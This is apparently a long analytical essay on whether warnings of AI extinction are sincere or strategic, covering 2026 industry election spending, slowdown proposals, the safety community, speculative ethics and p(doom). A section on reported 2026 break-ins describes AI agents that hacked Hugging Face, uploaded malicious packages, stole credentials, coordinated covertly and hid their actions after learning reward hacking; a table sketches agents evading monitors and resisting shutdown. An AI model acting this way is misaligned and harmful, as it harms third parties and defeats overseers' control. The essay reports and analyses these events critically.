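The industry had meanwhile turned to the 2026 congressional elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million given by AI companies, their executives and their investors to political groups tied to the industry. Meta separately planned to spend $65 million on state contests. Two rival networks of super PACs, which can spend without limit but can't give money to candidates, dominated the congressional races. The totals below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains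 After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which appeared before two of Leading the Future's races were decided.

| Network | Prominent donors | What it wants | Spending | Candidates elected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | One light national framework that overrides state laws | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 |
| Public First | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei | Stricter regulation | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |

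The success rates aren't comparable, because Leading the Future gave much of its money to candidates in safe seats. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law and who lost his primary. By late October, only 5% of the industry groups' direct spending had gone to close general-election races. Campaign experts told Sledge that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI was.

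OpenAI says it is independent of Leading the Future, but the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of global policy was said to have helped conceive the group. Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and the company's president then paid to defeat a man who had turned such worries into law. This spending is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI's leaders spread fear to get regulated.

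Companies can also capture regulation without raising fears of extinction, by getting a weak national law that overrides strict state ones. Leading the Future's spokesman argued for a national framework by appealing to American jobs and victory over China.

The accusation fits Anthropic better, because the company warns of disaster, asks for rules and funds a group that supports candidates who would pass them. Sledge adds that Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit linked to Public First on condition that none of the money go to elections. But the state laws Anthropic supports apply to Anthropic itself and mostly exempt start-ups, so if they weaken any competitor, it will be another large company such as Meta.

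### "Go ahead"

In September 2026, days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed. This gave their critics a stronger argument, because a limit on the pace of AI development can protect the leading company even if it applies to every company.

Suppose two companies improve their models at the same rate and one is six months ahead. If a law halves both speeds, the gap in ability stays the same, but the follower now needs a year to reach the leader's current level. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this as reassurance, but a critic of cartels would also expect the leader to want such a slowdown.

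The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* concludes that Amodei's plan would hugely benefit Anthropic, whatever his intentions. It also questions the independence of the outside evaluators he wants to place inside AI companies. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, says it takes no money from AI companies. But the magazine reports that some of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose former leader Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, which gives Accenture an obvious reason to be lenient. Family ties are weaker evidence of bias, but a government could remove both worries by choosing and paying the evaluators itself.

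In a 13 September post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that they can slow the frontier by themselves, without an exemption from antitrust law or an approval process that would replace liability for harm their products cause. He thought they already had a selfish reason to do so, since a damaging cyberattack by their models could expose them to enormous lawsuits. He added that slowing down would earn them goodwill, and that if they didn't, everyone would know their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt.

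His challenge exposes a real weakness in the companies' position, because each could delay its next model without anyone's permission. But it doesn't distinguish cynical companies from frightened ones, since a frightened company may also refuse to slow down if it expects a rival to overtake it and do the same dangerous work less carefully. Two rivals might slow down if each could rely on the other to do the same, but antitrust law exists to prevent dominant companies from agreeing to hold back their products.

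Some critics on the left don't accept that excuse. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", though they too want safety talks under a different structure. Elon Musk suggested another kind of slowdown, in which companies could hold new abilities back from the public, though he expected research to continue, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding releases would do little about the danger Amodei describes, which arises inside the companies when AI helps to build better AI.

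### Companies that began with a warning

Fear of superintelligence helped create three of the companies now racing towards it. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, had already written about the danger. He and Demis Hassabis met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference organised by Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute.

In February 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That May he told Musk, in an email that later emerged in a lawsuit, that people almost certainly couldn't stop AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. They launched OpenAI in December. Altman has since said that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funding and was critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

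Anthropic repeated the pattern in 2021, when a group left OpenAI to found it because they thought OpenAI was losing sight of safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to existential risk research, led its first round of investment. Amodei thought a careful company could show others how to behave. In his November essay, he admits that although a leading company has more influence, "being ahead also accelerates the field".

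This is the best evidence that warnings can speed up a race, but it doesn't show by how much. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 to improve translation. Meta and many Chinese companies, which were not founded out of fear of extinction, have also built large models. Without the warnings, perhaps the race would still have begun, but a few years later. If extinction is a serious possibility, those years might have mattered a great deal.

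But the warnings influenced the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, who started those companies while the subject was still disreputable. They took the idea from a small circle of people who largely shared it. A wider debate might have exposed them earlier to the objection that several groups could each decide to build superintelligence first for everyone's good, but it might also have led more people to start such companies. Public argument since 2023 has made the objection familiar, but it hasn't persuaded any of the three companies to stop.

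### Races between countries

The editors of Nature claimed in 2023 that talk of doomsday encourages nations to race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had examined such rhetoric in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), treating talk of a race and an actual race as separate dangers. In an actual race, competitors may cut corners on safety and governance, and the risk of conflict grows. Talk alone can also do damage, because a government that believes its rival is racing has a reason to start.

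Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote their paper in late 2017, when China had just announced its ambition to lead the world in AI and few politicians mentioned extinction. Talk of an AI race therefore doesn't depend on fear of superintelligence. But it has become more explicit since superintelligence became a respectable subject. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme, on the scale of the Manhattan Project, to acquire AGI.

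Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argued that the reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to. A government would race if it thought superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But a rival that believed the same might go to war before the leader finished. Rushing would also make it more likely that humans lose control of the system, and a government that won would hold so much power that liberal democracy might not survive at home.

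This suggests that governments are more likely to race if they learn that superintelligence would be immensely powerful but not that nobody knows how to control it, which would give them a reason to hesitate. Trump seems to have accepted the first claim and rejected the second. Salon reports that he called an AI apocalypse a "hoax" and told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins."

Amodei's proposals contain some race rhetoric. He writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and he wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China while asking its government to cooperate on safety. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called his plan an attempt to curb China's development and preserve American hegemony. A warning from American and Chinese scientists, with no export controls attached, would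 be much harder to dismiss this way.

The executives' calls to slow down still count against the simplest form of the Nature editors' argument. Hassabis and Musk also supported Amodei, so the leaders of four companies in the race have now asked for some limit on it. Their warnings are the main reason people in power are discussing how to slow the race, though they may also have helped to start it.

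### Who counts as an expert

The companies may gain authority from the debate even if they gain no money. The linguist Emily Bender, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", objected in September 2026 to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Prospect, which quotes her, gives an example of journalists deferring to insiders. The presenter of the BBC's Newsnight answered "Wow. Oh my god" when Hinton said that a chance of extinction above 10% was "not unreasonable".

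An engineer at Anthropic knows things about its models that no outsider can know, but may know little about how armies make decisions or how a pandemic spreads, and a forecast of extinction depends on those too. Bender wants many kinds of expertise to counter the companies' power. A presenter therefore has good reason to ask Hinton how he reached his number, and to invite a virologist or a historian of war as well as another computer scientist.

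The most detailed study of the community that warns about distant AI risk is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues. They examined how the community forms its beliefs through web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They describe an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence* with a campus group, takes a job building language models at a technology company and keeps up with safety research on the community's forums. She eventually realises that the people who shaped her career also shape what governments think about AI.

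Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another. Forums supply the questions, donors fund people to answer them, and prizes reward answers that the community finds persuasive. Its members then take their ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations. Ahmed and colleagues call this an epistemic community, using a looser definition than Peter Haas's, which requires a common policy goal. In a podcast, *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed links the community's sense of urgency to American fear that China will build AGI first.

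Donors have extended this influence to Washington. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays the salaries of fellows who work on technology policy in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Horizon describes itself as non-partisan. Congress is short of technical staff, and scientific societies have placed fellows there for decades. But an office that accepts free help from one donor's network will probably hear that network's concerns first, even if nobody tells the fellows to raise them.

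Companies' safety frameworks, which set out which dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them, raise a similar problem. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Black racism and AI, objects that companies write them internally, without democratic deliberation or input from the communities affected. It also repeats an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that the safety movement's ideas descend from eugenics. Companies could address the first objection by changing who makes the decisions. But whether a model is dangerous doesn't depend on where the movement's ideas came from.

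Members of the community can reply that they worked outside universities partly because universities didn't want the subject, as David Krueger's experience of ridicule suggests. Transformer argues that by building their own institutions they escaped academia's baggage, and perhaps lost some of its strengths. They can also point out that people who notice a danger early are usually few and often know each other. Bo and colleagues report that the field has responded to criticism of its uniformity by taking in work on governance and on the wider systems in which people use AI. The reaction was less impressive when someone posted the abstract of Ahmed's study on LessWrong, where the few comments were mostly about how hard it was to read.

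Outsiders would have less reason to worry about a close-knit community if they could check its results. Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University examined ten alignment papers in a pilot for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). Nine discussed their own limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. The sample is very small and only one person assessed it, but even the upper end of his margin of error puts the share of papers citing such a check at 28%. Publicly funding replications of important safety experiments would do more to correct the community's mistakes than excluding the community from the debate.

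### Telling sincere warnings from strategic ones

A person who warned about AI before having anything to sell is harder to accuse of marketing. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) defends Musk this way, noting that he gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before critics first called his warnings a tactic. But Musk helped found OpenAI in the same year as the gift, so the timing is weaker evidence than the survey claims. I. J. Good is a clearer case because he had no AI company.

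Private records are better evidence of whether a warning is sincere, because someone who warns for strategic reasons should sound calmer in private, where there is nobody to impress. Altman's email to Musk was about as worried as his public writing that year, which suggests that he meant it at the time. Coxon, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks describe real fear inside Anthropic.

People can also show that they are sincere by acting against their own interests. Coxon gave up equity when he left. Amodei says that Anthropic has several times sacrificed revenue or much of its lead for its mission, but outsiders need to check how much it lost and whether it had other reasons. Sacks's remark about lawsuits suggests a more demanding test. A company that fears its own product should accept safety rules that leave it fully liable for harm. If it supports the rules only in exchange for immunity, it probably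 wants the immunity more than the rules.

None of these tests can rule out mixed motives. Amodei may believe everything in his essay and also see that a slowdown would benefit a company that is ahead.

The warnings could do harm even if they were proven sincere. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic probably did fear superintelligence, and they sped up its development anyway. A warning can frighten legislators into a bad law or lead them to a good one, whether or not it is sincere. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but he objects to letting the head of the leading company decide how fast everyone should go.

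## How much speculation a serious debate can bear

Even if legislators knew a warning about superintelligence was sincere, they would still have to decide how seriously to take it. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so any claim about one is partly speculation. Some critics think this speculation is itself harmful, because it leads people to treat a guess as an emergency. Philosophers developed that objection nearly twenty years ago in a dispute about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms.

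### How the "if" disappears

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticised ethicists who discussed immortality and mind-reading machines as though both were on their way. He noticed that they often began a sentence with something that might happen and ended it by demanding attention now, treating the possibility as a certainty without offering any evidence.

One of his examples concerns AI. Some futurologists argued that if machine intelligence made machines act more and more like agents, governments would need to change criminal law to hold them responsible. The argument can go wrong in three steps:

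1. If machines ever became full agents, courts would have to decide whether to punish them. This is true and commits nobody to anything.
2. Machines are becoming agents, and the law isn't ready. The "if" has gone.
3. Anyone who opposes reform is leaving society unprepared. Doubters now have to defend themselves, while the person who made the prediction does not.

Warnings of extinction can go wrong in the same way. Few people would dispute that if someone built a superintelligence that nobody could control, it might kill everyone. But a campaigner who says "we have ten years to stop AI from killing everyone" assumes that someone will build it, that this will happen soon and that nobody will be able to control it. The campaigner may have good reasons for all three assumptions, but listeners need to hear those reasons.

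Nordmann thought people had handled global warming better. They asked whether the trend was real and whether they could stop it, instead of saying that the Netherlands would soon be under water if warming continued and then debating the ethics of living under water. Those two questions are about the present, and Nordmann thought ethicists who skipped such questions were wasting people's limited capacity for moral concern.

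Nordmann also accused Nick Bostrom of reversing the burden of proof. Bostrom had argued that because nobody could safely assume human-level AI would not exist by 2050, it was important to consider that it might. Nordmann replied that failing to rule something out is no reason to take it seriously. That is a fair objection to an argument from mere possibility. But his judgment that human-level AI was too incredible to plan for looks much worse now that some of the world's most valuable companies are trying to build something more powerful.

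### Choosing between possible futures

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008. According to King, Whitaker and Jones in *Speculative Ethics*, she reasoned that some possible futures would be very good and others very bad. People should work out which to pursue and which to avoid, and this takes ethical judgment. Ethicists therefore have to think about things that may never happen. If they wait until a technology arrives, they can only help to deal with the damage.

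Roache thought this applied even to very unlikely outcomes. A rescue team will search for a child lost in a cave even when it probably won't find the child alive.

King and colleagues accept that some unlikely futures deserve attention, but object that Roache's argument gives no way to identify which ones. They change her example so that several children are lost in different caves and there aren't enough rescuers. In that case, they argue, the team should start where it is most likely to succeed. They also point out that nobody can prove that a newly synthesised chemical won't destroy the ozone layer, and that it would be ridiculous to ban all chemical synthesis for that reason.

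Their version of the cave example leaves out how many children are in each cave. If one cave held a single child and another held a thousand, the rescuers would have to consider the numbers as well as the chance of success. Extinction is like the cave with a thousand children if its probability is low, but like the ozone-destroying chemical if its probability is practically zero. We can't use a general rule against speculation to decide which comparison is right.

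King and colleagues also describe two earlier cases, which suggest different lessons. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler imagined tiny self-replicating machines that would turn the world into "grey goo". The image dominated public views of nanotechnology, annoyed people working in the field, and probably drew attention away from more realistic problems such as toxic particles. Drexler later accepted that manufacturing at that scale didn't require self-replicating machines.

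The other case is the Human Genome Project, which spent 5% of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions. In 1999 its best-known leader, Francis Collins, imagined that by 2010 doctors would prescribe preventive drugs based on a patient's genes. This didn't happen on anything like the scale he expected. But King and colleagues concede that the early work on ethics still helped governments write useful guidelines and laws. It dealt with problems such as employers and insurers misusing genetic information, which could arise with much simpler tests than Collins had in mind. Work on distant AI risk is more likely to be useful in the same way if it also helps with less powerful systems.

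### What 81 papers took for granted

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined how well academics support their claims about existential risk from AI. In September 2024 they searched two databases of peer-reviewed research, Scopus and Web of Science, for articles that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction". They found 233 results and kept 81 after removing duplicates and articles that didn't fit. At least two of the three researchers read each paper. They recorded how it defined AI, how it dealt with probability and time, and what it assumed about economic and political conditions.

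A large share of the papers linked loss of control to machines becoming conscious, self-aware or autonomous, often without evidence that this could happen. Many gave probabilities or dates. One argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100, while another suggested that AI agents built on language models could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe to about 0.05%. Hardly any discussed the chips, data centres, investment and political decisions such an AI would depend on.

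This last omission is the most serious. Someone who predicts that an AI will rapidly improve itself should explain where it will get the computing power and what the people who own the computers will do meanwhile. One exception among the 81 was a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that predictions of runaway growth leave out physical limits and the falling productivity of research.

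The criticism about consciousness is fair to the papers but does little to show that AI is safe, because a program can break into a server without being aware of anything.

Bareis and colleagues mostly report their findings in words such as "many" and "almost no", so readers can't tell exactly how common each fault was. Their databases also left out books, forum posts and most preprints, although they acknowledge that such publications dominate the debate. They end by calling these futures "wishful worries", meaning problems we would be glad to have instead of the real ones, and say they are not plausible enough for policymakers to prioritise. That conclusion goes too far, because a claim can be true even when people argue for it badly.

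Their account of the politics is also doubtful. They write that ties between Vice President JD Vance and the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped make existential risk central to American policy. But Andreessen's firm has spent heavily to elect candidates who favour light regulation, and President Trump has called an AI apocalypse a hoax.

### What is wrong with p(doom)

A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Bareis and colleagues object that such figures make a guess look like a measurement and the person offering it look like an expert on the future.

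A single figure also hides why people disagree. Suppose a catastrophe requires people to build superintelligence this century, lose control of it, and then fail to recover. Someone who gives each step a 50% chance, given the steps before it, gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. At 80% per step the total is 51%, and at 20% it is 0.8%. The highest total is 64 times the lowest, though the estimates for each step differ only by a factor of four. People can look for evidence about a step much more easily than about "doom". Such calculations still need care, because each added step lowers the total and the list may leave out other routes to the same disaster.

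There is also no good way to score the estimates. A weather forecaster can check whether it rained on about a tenth of the days she gave a 10% chance of rain. Extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to check. If humanity survives, someone who said 1% will look wiser than someone who said 20%, even if 20% was the more reasonable estimate at the time.

But avoiding numbers can make a debate worse. One person might use "a real possibility" to mean 1% and another might use it to mean 50%, and they could argue without noticing the difference. A number is useful when the speaker specifies the event, the date by which it would happen, and how they arrived at the estimate. Journalists have little reason to print a number without those details.

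In 2026, Breakthrough Journal published a different objection by two writers who have spent much of their careers criticising predictions of environmental doom. They say they have no special knowledge of AI but have learned to examine the exact route to a supposed disaster. They discuss a 2025 study in which the RAND Corporation, a research institute, tried to rule out various ways AI might cause extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war because there aren't enough usable warheads to kill everyone, though hundreds of millions or even billions might die. But it found it plausible that AI could secretly produce huge quantities of extremely potent greenhouse gases. The two writers ask why an AI that could secretly take over that much industry couldn't build more warheads.

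They conclude that extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety, since a nuclear war caused by AI would be unthinkable even if some people survived it. This is a good reason to discuss a wider range of disasters, but a less persuasive reason to stop discussing loss of control, which could be permanent and terrible even if nobody died.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who regard AI as a normal technology, think people have overlooked the possibility that warnings of extinction are sincere but wrong. They also think the warnings are counterproductive, partly because journalists give them far more space than better-supported dangers. They agree that governments prepare too little for disasters, and even think researchers should study Dario Amodei's claim that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet. But they think AI mainly worsens existing dangers,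 such as cyberattacks and engineered pandemics, so they put more faith in strengthening society's defences than in aligning the models.

Their main example of neglect also raises a problem for their argument. In 2019 experts warned that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people, and that most countries could prepare adequately for $1 to $2 per person per year. The warning was sober and well supported, but governments did little, and even after COVID-19 they hadn't provided most of the necessary money. If calm warnings don't work either, it is harder to attribute poor policy to alarming ones.

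### Scientists can also be too cautious

Some climate scientists think their profession is too cautious in warning of danger, though it has long been accused of alarmism. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), the NASA climate scientist James Hansen describes giving evidence in a lawsuit that car makers had brought against California. He had said that seas would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. The car makers' lawyer asked him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed. He couldn't immediately do so, although several had told him privately how worried they were.

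Hansen suspected that caution was good for a scientist's career. In 1978 John Mercer had warned that burning fossil fuels could cause the West Antarctic ice sheet to disintegrate, and Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called the warning alarmist as more authoritative. He says the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his research after he published a 1981 paper on the likely effects of fossil fuels. He thought scientists worried more about "crying wolf" than about staying silent during a disaster, because the embarrassment of a false alarm would come sooner.

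These were mostly personal impressions, and Hansen admitted that he couldn't prove them. BioEd Online reports that his impatience with scientific caution had dismayed some of his colleagues.

*Climate change prediction*, a 2013 paper by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, reviewed studies that compared past predictions with what happened. In 2001 the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, had projected that seas would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 they rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic sea ice also melted faster than the models predicted. Temperatures rose about as fast as expected, and the IPCC's first report had predicted too much warming, but overall the scientists had underestimated more often than they had exaggerated. Brysse and colleagues call this "erring on the side of least drama". They suggest that scientists value restraint, and so demand more evidence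 for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one.

Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that they had few predictions to work with and that other explanations are possible. Still, AI researchers may have made a similar mistake in 2009, when the panel at Asilomar advised them to reassure the public. Since 2022, however, researchers who fear extinction have been able to find employers, donors and colleagues who share that fear. Reticence probably influenced university departments in 2010 much more than it influences AI safety organisations today.

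Hansen also showed how leaving something out of a forecast can mislead people. In 2007 the IPCC projected a sea level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres this century. The range excluded possible rapid changes in ice flow because scientists couldn't yet estimate them. Many journalists reported that the danger had shrunk. Similarly, if a government report on AI covers only harms that people can already measure, a minister may assume that the others are negligible.

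Hansen's own estimate was speculative, but others could check it. He assumed that melting ice sheets would add 1 centimetre to sea levels between 2005 and 2015, and that this amount would double every decade. Over nine decades, the contributions of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 centimetres total 511 centimetres, or about 5 metres. He admitted that he couldn't prove the doubling time, but anyone with satellite measurements can check whether the ice sheets' contribution is doubling each decade, long before seas have risen 5 metres.

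### Do warnings cost scientists their credibility?

Many scientists keep quiet because they think the public will trust them less if they take sides. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in a 2017 experiment with more than 1,200 Americans. Each participant read one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from a plain report of a finding to support for a specific policy. Participants rated him about equally credible in every case except when he called for more nuclear power stations, which lowered his credibility but didn't significantly lower trust in climate scientists as a group. Calling for limits on carbon dioxide from power stations didn't lower his credibility, so people may have objected more to nuclear power than to advocacy itself.

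This suggests that an AI researcher could ask for safety rules without losing much trust. It is weaker evidence about a researcher who predicts that everyone might die by 2030, because an experiment that tests a single statement can't measure the trust lost if a prediction turns out to be wrong several years later.

Most research on false alarms concerns the weather. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more Americans in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. When the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher. People seem to tolerate false hurricane warnings better. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied residents of the Carolina coast, many of whom had evacuated in 1996 before a hurricane that largely missed them. Few of them cited that false alarm as a reason to stay when another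 hurricane approached two months later.

People hear many tornado warnings and learn within an hour whether each was right. A warning about superintelligence may take a decade to test, and if it gives no date, it can never be proved a false alarm. Jacob Coxon's warning is easier to test because it named the end of the decade. If 2030 passes safely, that won't refute a researcher who put the chance of disaster at 10%, since they thought survival much more likely. But the public may remember the date and forget the 10%, and give less attention to a better-supported warning in 2031.

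### What the break-ins of 2026 showed

Until recently, sceptics could point out that no AI had done anything much like what the warnings described. El Louadi made this argument at length in a paper dated 30 November 2025. He wrote that the theory of an AI catastrophe depended on sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness, and lethal misalignment that people couldn't correct, none of which had been observed. He also argued that progress was getting harder, because the yearly gain on a standard test called MMLU had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But gains on that test had to shrink as models approached the maximum score of 100%.

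The paper became badly out of date in July 2026, less than a year after it was published, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* describes the 91-page report that outside investigators published in August. About 1,200 agents had coordinated the break-in and the attempts to cover it up on message boards they had set up without permission, where they left tens of thousands of messages.

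OpenAI later acknowledged that its agents had also got into a German wiki and RubyGems, a site from which programmers download shared code. Researchers said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems and tried to steal login details, though OpenAI insisted the agents' actions were benign. Anthropic disclosed four intrusions by its models, and Meta disclosed one. In a September assessment, Anthropic said its models had been told they were in a simulation, and that it had found recklessness in the four cases but no attempt at concealment.

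An article in Breakthrough Journal says there is no sign that the OpenAI agents wanted anything. It explains that training had rewarded undetected cheating, so the agents had learned to cheat and to hide it. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power and a poorly secured test environment, and switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. The writers know of no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in a commercial model with reasonable safeguards.

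This explanation rules out a machine rebellion, but it is also close to what safety researchers had predicted. They had warned about reward hacking for ten years, and their warnings never depended on machines wanting anything. The reminder about test conditions is more useful because it gives companies specific things to fix.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Her judgment deserves attention because she had studied the evidence closely, but nobody knows how much a full takeover would require or whether the hardest part is still to come. The agents didn't have to survive a determined effort by governments and companies to shut them down.

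How much the incident should change a person's mind depends on what they would have expected to see anyway. Suppose someone previously put the chance of eventually losing control of AI at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If she thinks such a break-in was twice as likely in a world where control will eventually fail as in one where it won't, her odds should rise to 2 to 9, or about 18%. If she thinks careless security would have led to a break-in just as often in either world, she should stay at 10%. Cotra and the writers in Breakthrough Journal could agree on every fact in the report and still disagree about how likely the break-in was in one world compared with the other.

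In October, the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. But if models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, that reassurance won't last as they improve.

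In the break-ins, agents broke their instructions together and tried to hide it, which refutes El Louadi's suggestion that misalignment was only an ordinary engineering defect with no strategic side. The break-ins don't show that people can't correct this behaviour, that it would lead to extinction, or that AI can keep improving itself.

### What a speculative claim should include

People who want others to act on a speculative claim should say how the harm would happen, what they expect to see first and by when, and what would prove them wrong. The table applies these standards to an invented warning about AI agents escaping control.

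| Standard | Too vague to examine | Specific enough to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | AI will turn against us | Training rewards undetected cheating, so an agent learns to evade its monitors and copies itself to outside computers |
| Observable signs | Models are becoming frightening | Agents steal login details, pay for computing power and hide their activity |
| Date | Soon | By the end of 2028 |
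| What would refute it | Nothing | By that date, no agent has kept running for 30 days against its developer's efforts to stop it |

If no agent did this by the end of 2028, the forecast would be wrong, but an escape might still happen later. The forecaster should then explain what they misjudged before offering a new date. The only useful signs of extinction are those that come before it, just as Hansen's critics can measure the ice without waiting for a flood.

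Deception makes it harder to say what would count as a refutation. Navaie points out that an advanced model might hide unsafe behaviour during a test, so a pass could be a sign of deception. This is a reasonable concern, but if good behaviour is treated as evidence of danger just as bad behaviour is, no result can count in the model's favour. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by checking their methods first. For example, one team could train a hidden fault into a model and ask another team to find it. If the second team regularly succeeds, a clean result on a new model is some evidence that it is safe.

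Sceptics should meet the same standards. Navaie argues that safety claims need stronger evidence when failure would be more severe, and that researchers should treat them as guesses that have to survive hard tests. "We can always switch it off" is a prediction too, and whoever makes it should say what would change their mind. When someone asked Timnit Gebru to debunk an account of the Hugging Face break-in, she replied that she hadn't spent decades in research to explain that the Cookie Monster isn't real, without saying what evidence would persuade her.

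These standards would be too strict for deciding what people may say at all. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, an article on the ethics of computing, argues that speculative thinking lets people raise questions they might otherwise never ask. A piece for the Oxford Martin School sensibly suggests that the more someone has to guess about a technology's features, the more they should stick to theory and avoid practical recommendations. I. J. Good's 1965 paper on the intelligence explosion described a clear mechanism and was well worth publishing. But it would have been a poor basis for a law, since it gave no early signs to look for and Good wrongly thought that people would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

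## What policymakers did once the subject was respectable

In November 2023, representatives of 28 countries met at Bletchley Park in Britain for the first international summit on AI safety. The European Union and all 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it.

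In an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals called the summit a missed opportunity. They said it had shut out the people most affected by AI, such as workers an algorithm could fire and borrowers it could reject because of their postcode.

The declaration was not binding, but governments set up institutions alongside it. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test new models, and the summit led to the international report that Yoshua Bengio chairs. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the level of risk at which they would refuse to develop or release a model.

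### How "safety" went out of fashion

The organisers of the next meeting, in Paris in February 2025, called it the AI Action Summit. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The closing statement was mostly about making AI open, inclusive and sustainable, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. Dario Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity, a phrase campaigners had used about Bletchley for nearly the opposite reason. A year later, the Indian government called its meeting in Delhi the AI Impact Summit, and governments there concentrated on spreading access to AI and its economic benefits.

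Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Roughly a year later, officials also dropped "safety" from the name of a related consortium of about 280 outside organisations, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

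These changes did not help people campaigning against bias, although anyone who thinks that distant AI risk crowds out present harms might have expected them to. British ministers announced that the renamed institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on the most serious risks. In Washington, Vance objected to heavy regulation of AI, whatever harm it was meant to prevent.

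The two institutes then developed very differently. In April 2026 the White House removed the American centre's new director after four days in the job, and in June it stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. By November the centre still had no permanent leader, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House, two former officials told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

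The British institute has no regulatory powers either, but its staff kept finding weaknesses in new American models. Transformer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic listed several of these weaknesses in the documents they published with their models, but none found by the American centre. The institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister. Dropping "safety" from its name evidently did the institute much less damage than the American centre suffered from losing a director, a budget and the freedom to publish.

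The Trump administration could still act forcefully against models it considered dangerous. In 2026 it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and held up OpenAI's GPT 5.6 before approving it. But according to Transformer, the export controls resulted from a struggle for influence among the president's advisers, officials and business leaders, and the government's own testers had little say.

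### Persuading legislators one at a time

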